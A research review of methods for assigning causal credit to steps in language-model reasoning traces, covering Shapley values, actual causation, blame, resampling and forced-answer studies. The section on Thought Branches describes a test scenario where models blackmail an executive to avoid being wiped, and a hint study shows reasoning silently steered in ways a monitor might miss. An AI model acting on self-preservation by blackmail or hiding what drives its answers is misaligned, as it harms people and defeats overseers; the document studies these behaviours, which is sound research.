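Zhang proves that text records of past runs alone can leave even the sign of a step's credit undetermined. The proof uses two possible worlds that produce identical records, although the step's credit is +1/2 in one and −1/2 in the other. Records therefore can't always replace restoring a state and running on from it, even though doing so can take a lot of compute.

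For example, a server fault might be due to a crashed process half of the time and a full queue the other half. The agent sees a status message that the log omits. It restarts the server after a crash and waits when the queue is full, and it always succeeds. The log therefore contains equal numbers of restarts and waits, all followed by success.

In one world, restarting would fix either fault, but waiting would fix only the full queue. Always restarting would then succeed every time and always waiting would succeed half the time, so the credit of restarting against waiting is 1 − 1/2 = +1/2. In the other world, waiting would fix either fault, but restarting would fix only the crash, so the credit is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. Both worlds would produce the same logs, however many were collected, because the agent never restarts the server when the queue is full and never waits after a crash. To find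 out which world is the real one, someone would have to restore one of those situations and try the step the agent didn't take.

A program that predicts success from this log would be perfectly accurate in both worlds. It would predict success after either step, so its prediction would not change when the agent acted, even though the causal contribution would still be +1/2 or −1/2.

Prediction can also get the sign of a step's effect wrong even when both kinds of step appear in every situation. Suppose a model checks its work on 10 per cent of easy questions and 90 per cent of hard ones, and faces equal numbers of each. A check raises its success rate from 90 to 95 per cent on easy questions and from 20 to 30 per cent on hard ones. Yet traces with a check succeed only 36.5 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for traces without one, because most checks are made on hard questions. A predictor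 given only whether the model made a check would correctly predict a lower success rate for traces with one, but assigning credit on that basis would penalise a step that helps on both kinds of question.

Records of past runs can support an estimate of a step's causal effect on the outcome under two conditions. Among runs in the same recorded state, the choice of step must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Each step under comparison must also have some chance of occurring in that state. A reasoning trace without tools comes close to meeting both conditions, because the text contains what the model works from and the software chooses each token at random. But long traces rarely share the same text, so a learned predictor has to generalise from different ones. An agent's log often fails the first condition because it omits part of the state.

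Zhang therefore sorts evidence about credit into four tiers, from highest to lowest: reruns from a restored state; records that meet the two conditions; counterfactuals that depend on an assumed model, such as fixed-draw answers about a single run; and predictions and other stand-ins. Zhang allows that evidence from any tier can be useful. A training method might work well with credit that is merely predictive, but its success would not show that the credited steps caused the outcomes.

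### Two claims that are each enough

Even a perfect rerun can give a misleading result when several steps support the same conclusion, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose a trace states that Ankara lies in Anatolia and also that it lies east of the Bosporus, and the model answers "Asia" if either claim is present but fails if both are missing. Removing either claim alone doesn't change the answer, so each gets zero credit, even though removing both would make the model fail.

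The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by adding the claims one at a time in every possible order. Each claim's credit is the average gain in the outcome when it is added. If the Anatolia claim comes first, it raises the outcome from 0 to 1, and the Bosporus claim then adds nothing. In the opposite order, the Bosporus claim adds 1 and the Anatolia claim adds nothing. Each claim therefore receives (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2. The credits always add up to the total gain, claims that play identical roles get equal credit, and a claim that never adds anything gets zero.

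Leo Gao's post *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought* (2023) applied the Shapley value to reasoning traces. Gao first had GPT-4 solve school mathematics problems, then changed one number in its reasoning by up to 3 and let it continue. Of the answers that had been right, 68 per cent stayed right. The model may have treated the new number as a typing error, as one reader suggested, or may have had the right value from elsewhere. If a model uses the majority value from three places where the same value appears, changing any one of them has little effect, but the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit.

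To estimate these values, Gao replaced numbers in the trace with underscores and measured how likely each later number remained. In one example, credit was spread more widely for GPT-4 than for two earlier models, which may mean that stronger models draw on more sources at once. A single example is weak evidence, and Gao notes that the underscores may make the model behave unusually. Gao also set negative values to zero, so a number that misled the model would look irrelevant.

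A trace with n steps has 2ⁿ combinations to test, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for a trace of 144 sentences, so researchers test a random sample of orders of the steps instead. Zhang describes a training method, SCAR, that does this for segments of a trace.

Another reader of Gao's post objected that Shapley values assume the parts can arrive in any order, while order matters in language. In the Istanbul trace, for example, some combinations would include the withdrawal in step 4 but omit the claim that it withdraws. Calculating the Shapley value requires a success rate for these combinations, even though the model would almost never produce them.

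The Shapley values are also the same whether either claim is enough to reach the answer or the model needs both. If it needs both, whichever claim is added second gets the 1, so each again averages 1/2. Removing one claim would then lose the answer, whereas it is harmless when either is enough. A developer deciding whether a step is safe to cut would therefore need the removal test as well.

### A claim withdrawn before it could act

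In cases of pre-emption, two steps could each have produced the answer, but only one did. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, yet most people would call her throw the cause.

Like Billy, a withdrawn claim can be a backup that would have produced the same outcome if the actual cause had been absent. Suppose a model is asked which continent Turkey's capital is in. It writes that the capital is Izmir, corrects this to Ankara and answers "Asia". Both cities are in Asia, so if the model had not recalled Ankara, it would have kept Izmir and given the same answer. A simple removal test would therefore show no effect from the correct fact, even though the model based its answer on it.

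To handle such cases, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined "actual cause", the cause of one particular event. They describe a situation using variables and equations that determine each variable from the others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a simpler version with three conditions. The cause and the outcome must both have happened. It must be possible to prevent the outcome by changing the cause while keeping some other facts as they actually were. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts.

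In Suzy's case, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Without her throw, the bottle would then have stayed whole, so her throw is a cause. No fact about the actual situation can be held fixed to make the outcome depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws. In the trace, we hold fixed the fact that the model did not base its answer on Izmir. Without the claim about Ankara, it would then have had no basis for "Asia". The claim about Ankara is therefore a cause of the answer, and the withdrawn claim about Izmir is not. But if the slip prompted the model to recall Ankara, and the model would otherwise have failed, the slip was a cause too.

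The original Istanbul claim pointed to a different answer, so it is more like a detour. Halpern discusses an engineer who switches a train onto the right-hand track, which later rejoins the left-hand one. The train arrives either way, so in a simple model the switch does not cause its arrival. But if the model has separate variables for the train's presence on each track, the switch counts as a cause, because the definition lets us imagine that the engineer leaves the switch alone and the train still does not take the left-hand track. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement based on how normal such imagined situations are, which would help to rule this one out. The definition makes the reasoning explicit, but someone still has to choose the variables.

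Unneeded checks raise a similar problem. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. The earlier definitions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned, while the 2015 version considers only what actually happened and does not count it. By the same reasoning, a model's check of an already correct calculation would not be a cause of the right answer, even if the check was prudent.

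These definitions assume that the equations determine what happens. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) notes that most work on actual causation does the same. Sampled text satisfies the assumption only if the random draws count as part of the situation. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) offers a definition that also covers random processes, and reports that its verdicts are almost identical to those of Beckers's previous definition.

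### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Being a cause is all or nothing, but responsibility can be shared. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure it by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause. If that number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1 / (k + 1). When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. When the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1.

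Unlike the Shapley value, this measure distinguishes between two claims that are each enough and two claims that the model needs together:

| Measure for each claim | Either claim is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing it | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a fixed amount. In the 11–0 election, they add up to 11/6. Each degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on one contributor, which is useful for judging how well a system would withstand the failure of a single part.

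Responsibility depends on how things really were, even if nobody could have known. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given the information available before the act:

blame = the sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × responsibility in that situation)

A firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame. None of them knows who has the bullet. The one who has it has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

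The degree of blame depends on which state of knowledge the calculation uses. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor did not know of the danger, the degree of blame relative to the doctor's actual beliefs is 0. If the medical literature described the danger and the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure, the degree of blame relative to what the doctor should have known is high. A calculation based on what the doctor learned from the death would give a third figure. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of these states of knowledge as relevant.

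An investigator assessing an AI agent must also choose which information to use when calculating blame. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that holds the only copy of some data, and the information in its context implied a 2 per cent chance of this. The deletion has a responsibility of 1 for the loss, but a degree of blame of only 0.02. If the agent could have listed the folder's contents first, the investigator might instead use the information the listing would have provided, which would bring the blame close to 1. Using only what the investigator discovered afterwards would assign high blame even to actions that were merely unlucky.

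Chockler and Halpern do not offer these measures as a full account of moral responsibility, because the measures leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. They also give no rule for what an agent should have known. In the Istanbul trace, the model produced the right capital three steps after the wrong one, so the fact was available to it in some sense. This may make the false claim more blameworthy, depending on whether the standard is what the model had written by step 2 or what it could have produced with a further check.

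## Experiments that regenerate the reasoning from a chosen step

Resampling tests whether a reasoning step changed the outcome. Researchers can delete the step, have the model continue from that point many times, and compare the answers with those from runs that keep the step. This requires a way to make the model continue a partly written trace, but no access to its weights or activations.

### From a deleted sentence to a score

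In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues apply the same procedure to each sentence of a trace:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model write 100 continuations, each of which begins with a new sentence in place of the old one.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and have the model write another 100 continuations. These also serve as the first set for the next sentence.
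3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

The third step is included because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and those continuations can't be used to learn what would have happened without the original sentence. To compare meanings, Bogdan and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the lists point in the same direction, is below 0.8, the median for the pairs of original and replacement sentences in the data.

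The resulting score is the sentence's counterfactual importance. With S for the original sentence and T for its replacement,

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T, where T is unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it, we divide each answer's probability without the sentence by its probability with the sentence and take the logarithm. We then average these logarithms, weighting each by the answer's probability without the sentence. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

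In the Istanbul trace, the model answers correctly 73 per cent of the time when it writes something other than the false claim, and 20 per cent of the time after the claim. With only two answers, right and wrong, the importance of the claim is

0.73 × ln(0.73 / 0.20) + 0.27 × ln(0.27 / 0.80) ≈ 0.945 − 0.293 ≈ 0.65

Without the filter on meaning, the first distribution would include the runs in which the model makes the same claim again. The comparison would then be between 60 and 20 per cent, and the score would fall to 0.38.

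The score does not show whether a step helped or hurt. The withdrawal in step 4 raises the chance of a right answer to 70 per cent, from about 1 per cent in runs that continue without it, and scores about 1.13. The harmful claim also gets a positive score, so a researcher has to look at the accuracies as well to tell which step helped.

### Forks at single tokens

*Forking Paths* had earlier applied a similar method to individual tokens. Bigelow and colleagues took one answer from GPT-3.5 for each question. At each token in the answer, they tried every alternative to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 per cent, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the resulting answers by the alternative's probability.

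One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common answer in continuations from each of the early positions. At the 34th token the model named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from then on nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name. The model's next false claim, that Mia Sara had appeared in the film in question, made little difference because nearly all continuations were already wrong.

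How often these abrupt changes occur depends on the task. A statistical test of answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks found no abrupt changes in the answers about coin flips, but found at least one in 63 per cent of the answers in which the model had to join the last letters of four names.

Analysing one of these short answers took about a million tokens. Regenerating from sentences reduces the number of positions, but reasoning traces are far longer. A trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, the average in *Thought Anchors*, needs 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout is about as long as the text it replaces, analysing one trace takes about 30 million tokens.

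### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and picked ten that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each of the ten, they analysed one correct and one incorrect trace, 20 in all. They left out everything after the point where more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer.

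Another model, GPT-4o, sorted the sentences by function. Calculations made up a third of them, planning 16 per cent, and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14 per cent. Planning and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance on average than calculations or recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on the same ten problems with an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

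A calculation can be necessary for the answer and still score low, because the model would have made it anyway once it had settled on a plan. Consistent with this, replacements for calculations were more often close in meaning to the original than replacements for planning sentences, which varied more. Forcing the model to answer early, which takes less compute, gives the opposite ranking, with calculations first.

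Scores are also noisier when fewer replacements are usable, and Bogdan and colleagues warn about sentences with fewer than ten. A KL divergence can't be negative, so chance differences tend to push it up. Two sets of 100 rollouts from the same evenly split distribution would score about 0.01 on average, while a set of 10 compared with a set of 100 would score about 0.06. This bias would raise the scores of calculations more than those of other sentences, so it is unlikely to explain why calculations scored lower. A more serious limitation is that all the results come from ten problems, chosen because the model solved them only some of the time. If a model nearly always solves a problem, a sentence can score high only by making the model much more likely to fail.

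Resampling can also show how one sentence affects a later one. The researcher compares how often the later sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears with and without the earlier one, rather than comparing final answers. In one of the problems, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 48 fours in the units place, one too few, and got a difference of 89 instead of 90. Writing down that difference made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark that it seemed large. The remark raised the chance of each of several later checks by 25 to 32 points, but the checks failed to find the mistake and the trace ended in a wrong answer.

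### Telling a fork from noise

When the true chance of a right answer is 50 per cent, an estimate from 100 rollouts is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and an estimate from 30 by about 9. A small jump between neighbouring sentences may therefore be sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues used 1.77 billion tokens to run 200 rollouts per position on 100 multiple-choice questions, and many of the small jumps disappeared. The remaining error shrank with the square root of the number of rollouts, as sampling noise would, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

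They also tried to save rollouts by pooling answers from neighbouring positions, except across points where the distribution seemed to change abruptly. With measurements at every fourth token, pooling made 30 rollouts about as accurate as 100 without it. But pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts at the largest forks, which matter most for assigning credit. Measuring at fewer positions also saves rollouts, but increasing the spacing from 4 to 16 tokens more than doubled the error near forks, because the measurements mostly missed them.

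### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence does not always remove its idea. If the false claim about Istanbul were replaced with "Let me list the main cities of Turkey", the model could still call Istanbul the capital in the next sentence. Because the replacement differs in meaning, the run would pass the filter and count as a run without the claim, even though the claim shaped its answer. Counterfactual importance would then understate the claim's effect.

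Macar and colleagues address this in *Thought Branches*, which they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They delete a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and let the model continue again. The number of rounds before the idea stays away is its resilience. A stricter score, which they call counterfactual++ importance, then uses only the runs in which the idea never returns:

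importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

This fixes one problem but introduces another, because it selects runs by what happened after the deletion. Suppose the sentence is a plan to threaten someone. Runs in which no such plan ever appears will rarely end in a threat. But the model may have dropped the plan because of some other thought that would have prevented the threat anyway, and the whole difference would still count toward the plan's score. High scores for plans therefore need more caution than low scores for other sentences.

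### A stated motive with almost no effect

Macar and colleagues used these measures on a test scenario adapted from work by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from its inbox that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at five o'clock and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models (two Qwen models, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1) and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence.

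Many of these traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." These were the easiest kind to remove and usually did not reappear after one to four rounds of removal. They scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter importance measure, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about the affair, scored higher. The ordinary importance score was roughly the same for all kinds of sentences, so the ranking depends on the stricter measure and how it selects runs.

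Other evidence, which does not depend on that selection, supports the low score for self-preservation. When Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences into traces, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Their labelling rules also counted any plan that stressed survival as self-preservation, which, if anything, should have raised its score.

Deleting a sentence about survival may not remove a drive to survive, though. The prompt still tells the model to analyse what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", and a model could respond to the threat of its own deletion without writing about it. Macar and colleagues therefore present the result as suggestive. It is good evidence that the written motive did not drive the decision, but only weak evidence about what did.

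### Edited text and the model's own text

Before resampling became common, researchers usually tested traces by editing them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used one model to write a mistaken version of a sentence, put it into another model's trace, and let the second model continue. In one algebra problem, the mistake changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent. The second model used the wrong figure in its calculation and got 6 per cent instead of 7.2. Because 6 per cent was not among the answer options, it picked 4.67.

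The traces averaged only four sentences and came from a 175-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions. Inserting a mistake changed the answer roughly 52 per cent of the time on algebra problems but only 7 per cent of the time on easy school science questions, averaged over the positions where the mistake could go. Lanham and colleagues took a stable answer as a sign that the model had reached it independently of the written reasoning. A stable answer could also mean that the model corrected the mistake, which would suggest that it was using the written reasoning.

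Macar and colleagues suspected that models often disregard text they would not have written. They call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy if not. To test this, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they let the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept the continuations that began with the intended thought.

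The off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the final decision, while some on-policy ones eliminated blackmail entirely. Yet in the blackmail scenario, 65 per cent of handwritten sentences and 67 per cent of on-policy ones changed the model's plan in the text immediately after them, so many of the changes prompted by handwritten sentences evidently did not last. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores the insertion or soon overwrites it.

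Some of the on-policy sentences' advantage may come from relevance rather than origin, because they could refer to the idea the model had just written down, while a typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this". The pattern also may not extend to other tasks. On mathematics problems, the model ignored 32 per cent of on-policy sentences but only 9 per cent of handwritten ones.

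Researchers still edit reasoning traces directly. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, a 2026 study of how models choose moves in a game, deletes the paragraphs that discuss the chosen move, restores some of them, and has the model decide again. This shows how the model responds to an edited trace, which is useful to a developer who intends to edit traces. It is a poor guide to what would have happened if the model had reasoned differently, because the model would not have written a trace with missing paragraphs.

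### Influences spread over many sentences

Sometimes the cause of an answer lies outside the trace. Macar and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of B answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

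The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint had nudged many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint. If they are right, the reasoning may contain no single false statement that a monitor could catch.

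Part of the climb was inevitable because every selected trace ended with the hinted answer. The share had to approach 100 per cent by the last sentence, whatever had caused the reasoning. For comparison, the blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* reports results from giving the same traces to two smaller models, after removing duplicate questions from the released data, which had only 38 different questions among 47 entries.

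| Model continuing the trace | Hinted answers with no trace | Hinted answers after the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 14 billion parameters | 30% | 99% |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5 billion | 29% | 93% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 31% | 77% |

Correct traces, written without any hint, pulled the two small models towards the right answer about as strongly as the hinted traces pulled them towards the hinted one. Qwen3 resisted some of the hinted traces, but mainly on questions where it already leaned towards the right answer, and it resisted correct traces where it leaned towards the hinted answer. The movement towards B therefore shows that models follow the reasoning they are given. The signs of the hint's influence are the smooth climb in the individual traces and the drop in second thoughts.

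Macar and colleagues also studied a bias that can be detected only across many traces. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, using CVs that were identical apart from the name. Resampling every trace heavily would have taken too much compute, so they generated 500 traces for each version of each CV, sampled one continuation from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. They measured a group's effect as the average change in the share of "yes" decisions after one of its sentences.

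Remarking that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised that share by up to 7.5 percentage points, while mentioning that one candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. The effect of calling a candidate overqualified is harder to interpret. Macar and colleagues report that it strongly encouraged a refusal, but their results for four of the eight CVs include "So maybe he's overqualified" among the sentences that favoured an interview, by about one point each.

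Sentences whose frequency differed between Black women and White men tended to push decisions in the direction of the overall bias, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap between the two groups. That figure is based on correlations within the sampled traces, not on resampling.

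### When the model runs out of tokens

Every rollout has a maximum length, and a low limit can make an ordinary step look like a turning point. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem, but each continuation may use only 1,000. Continuations will then succeed only from the 2,000th token onward, even if nothing important happened there.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested how often this happens, using 89 MATH problems and two small models from Google and Mistral. Bulut cut each trace at intervals and sampled continuations with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. As a control, the models also restarted each problem with as many tokens as the partial trace and its continuation had used together. An apparent breakthrough counted as real only if continuing the trace did much better than this fresh start and a fresh start with 4,096 tokens still could not solve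 the problem. One of the 178 problem-model pairs met both conditions.

Continuing a partial trace beat starting again with the same total number of tokens in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison. But given more tokens, fresh starts reached the success threshold in 11 of 13 cases, so the earlier reasoning had mostly saved work that the model could have redone.

The value of a partial trace therefore depends on how much the model may still write. A routine calculation can receive credit simply because it leaves less to do. This concern applies most to experiments with tight limits, such as *Forking Fast*, which capped continuations at 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other. It does not overturn the findings about plans and calculations, because Bulut compared long stretches of reasoning with no reasoning, while Bogdan and colleagues compared one sentence with another in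 the same position.

Bulut's results also show that a few rollouts can establish little. Of 148 partial traces that had succeeded one to three times in four attempts, 55 had a success rate of a quarter or less after four more attempts, 38 had a rate of three quarters or more, and 55 were still in between.

### Sentences, similarity and redundancy

The rule for deciding whether two sentences differ in meaning affects every score. Because the threshold is the median similarity, about half of all replacements count as different, even if nearly all of them are paraphrases. Similarity is also a crude measure of whether a change matters for the answer. "The capital of Turkey is Ankara" differs by only one word from the false claim about Istanbul, so an embedding model might rate the two as near-identical, and the filter would then discard the replacement that corrects the mistake.

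Sentences are a convenient unit, but one sentence can make several claims. Step 5 of the Istanbul trace both names Ankara and places it in Asia, and a single score doesn't show how much each claim contributed. The hint experiment has the opposite problem, because when an influence is spread over thirty sentences, each may get a negligible score.

Redundancy can also hide a step's contribution, as with the two claims about Ankara that are each enough for the answer. The stricter score in *Thought Branches* detects when the same idea returns, but not when a different idea has the same effect. Bogdan and colleagues name this as an open problem in their work.

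*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) objects that resampling requires a lot of compute and is not local enough. Once the model has rewritten the rest of the trace, the comparison no longer concerns the sentences it originally wrote. This results from measuring a total effect, and whether it matters depends on whether the goal is to explain the existing text or the final answer.

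Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring models as they run, which would take too much computation. The method also requires the complete reasoning trace and a way to restart the model partway through it, so it can't be used by someone who sees only a summary of a commercial model's reasoning. Their experiments, like those of Bogdan and Bulut, used models with downloadable weights, most of them small.

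## Cheaper measurements: early answers, attention and internal activations

Resampling a single trace can take about 30 million tokens, which is too many for studying thousands of traces or for scoring steps while a model is still writing. Methods that need less compute work with the text the model has already written. They cut the text short and prompt the model for an answer, track attention and activations inside the network, or suppress one step and record how the model's predictions change. These methods often disagree with resampling about which step mattered. The reasons are clearest in the trace about the base-16 number 66666, in which a model first settled on 20 binary digits and later on 19.

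### The base-16 trace

The right answer is 19 bits. Each of the number's five digits corresponds to four bits, which would make 20, but the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

Bogdan and colleagues print the trace sentence by sentence. The model reached 20 bits in sentence 8 and repeated it in sentence 11. Sentence 12 introduced a check, either by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero. The model turned to the decimal value in sentence 13 and had calculated it as 419,430 by sentence 32. This lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the model concluded in sentence 41 that the number has 19 bits. It then pointed out the conflict with its earlier answer, repeated the calculation, and suggested in sentence 66 that leading zeros do not count. By sentence 71 it still had not settled which answer was correct.

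Resampling gives sentence 13 the highest importance in the trace. When the model wrote a different sentence there, it sometimes proposed the same conversion in other words and got the right answer. In one failed continuation, it started directly on the binary digits and wrote the first 6 as 0110.

### Forcing an answer after each sentence

Bogdan and colleagues measure forced-answer importance by stopping the model after a sentence, appending "Therefore, the final answer is", and recording its answer. They do this 100 times after every sentence, then score each sentence by the KL divergence between the answer distributions before and after it. A forced answer takes only a few tokens, while a rollout can take thousands.

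This method misses the turning point at sentence 13. By then, the only answer in the text is 20, and a model forced to answer immediately can't carry out the conversion it has just proposed. The forced answer probably changes to 19 only around sentence 41, once the model has done the calculation. Resampling would give sentence 41 much less credit if the model was already likely to reach 19 after starting the conversion.

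A forced answer depends on how much of the solution the model has already written, while rollouts also include the work it would do next. This is why calculations rank first under forced answers in the other traces too, while plans and doubts rank higher under resampling. Forced answers are therefore useful for deciding when to stop a model, but they underrate sentences that lead to useful work later.

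### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find out when a model settles on its final answer. They tested three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ, the probability of the most likely first token of that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

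Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They also sorted the points in a trace into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with the full trace. Below the threshold, the model has no guess. Above it, the model's current answer is a "mid-guess" if it differs from the final answer and a "final guess" if it matches. In the base-16 trace, 20 would probably be a mid-guess and 19 the final guess.

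Every trace has a largest rise, so the boundary is informative only if that rise stands out. It stood out in 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, where it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Confidence then stayed above the threshold to the end of every trace, even though the models often went on to express doubts and recheck their work.

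Scalena and colleagues call this later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, by up to 5 in either direction. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when they cut the traces at the boundary and altered a fifth of the numbers before it, and in 95 per cent when they kept the full traces and altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary.

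The comparison is uneven because a model reading the full trace could still use the undamaged reasoning from before the boundary. With half of the numbers in the later text altered, the model kept its answer in only 72 per cent of runs, so different text after the boundary could have changed the result. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that the text the model actually wrote after the boundary rarely changed the answer it would have given if stopped at the boundary.

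A check that confirms a correct answer will always appear to have no effect when measured this way, even if it would have caught a mistake. A check that the model wrote down but never really carried out can look the same, so forced answers alone can't distinguish the two. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) argues that models don't really carry out some of the self-checks they write, and reports that adjusting a model's activations in a particular direction can make it reason through them.

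A forced answer can also settle before the model has finished reasoning. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added prompt pushes the model to commit to an answer it might have reconsidered. In the base-16 trace, the model had worked out 19 by sentence 41, but resampled continuations were not all correct until after sentence 73.

If the reasoning after the boundary has little effect, a system could save computation by stopping there. Finding the boundary with forced answers would require an extra run of the model after every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to detect when the final guess had arrived. The widely quoted saving of up to 55 per cent of reasoning tokens is the median for Gemma on the mathematics dataset used to train the probe, and for Qwen3 on whichever other dataset gave it the largest saving.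 The probe missed the boundary in a quarter of Gemma's traces on that mathematics dataset.

Stopping early also reduced accuracy. On mathematics problems, stopping as soon as the probe detected a final guess saved 39 per cent of the tokens and kept 89 per cent of the full accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26 per cent of the tokens and kept 98 per cent of the accuracy. The trade-off was poor on logic puzzles, where stopping early saved only 6 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97 to 86 per cent.

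These results come from traces in which reasoning clearly raised the model's confidence and from questions with a single checkable answer. Judgments that weigh conflicting evidence may not settle so abruptly. In *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz gave an 8-billion-parameter model invented criminal cases and forced a verdict after each sentence of its reasoning. In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in the defendant's flat. The model moved sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and the paraphernalia, then back towards neutral after one giving the defendant's innocent explanation for the scales and bags. In some cases the verdict changed partway through the trace, and the balance could shift considerably even in the last few sentences. This was a five-day training project, so it is better evidence that gradual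 or late decisions occur than of how common they are.

### Where the model's attention goes

A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens as it writes each new one. Each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight and takes in information in proportion to those weights. The model in the base-16 example has 1,920 heads. Researchers can record the heads' weights in a single pass over a finished trace, so attention is among the signals that take the least computation to collect.

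Bogdan and colleagues average these weights to find how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate their attention on a few sentences. They identify these "receiver heads" by calculating the kurtosis of each head's averages, which is high when a few values lie far from the others. The same heads tended to have high kurtosis on different problems, with a correlation of .67 between two halves of the problem set.

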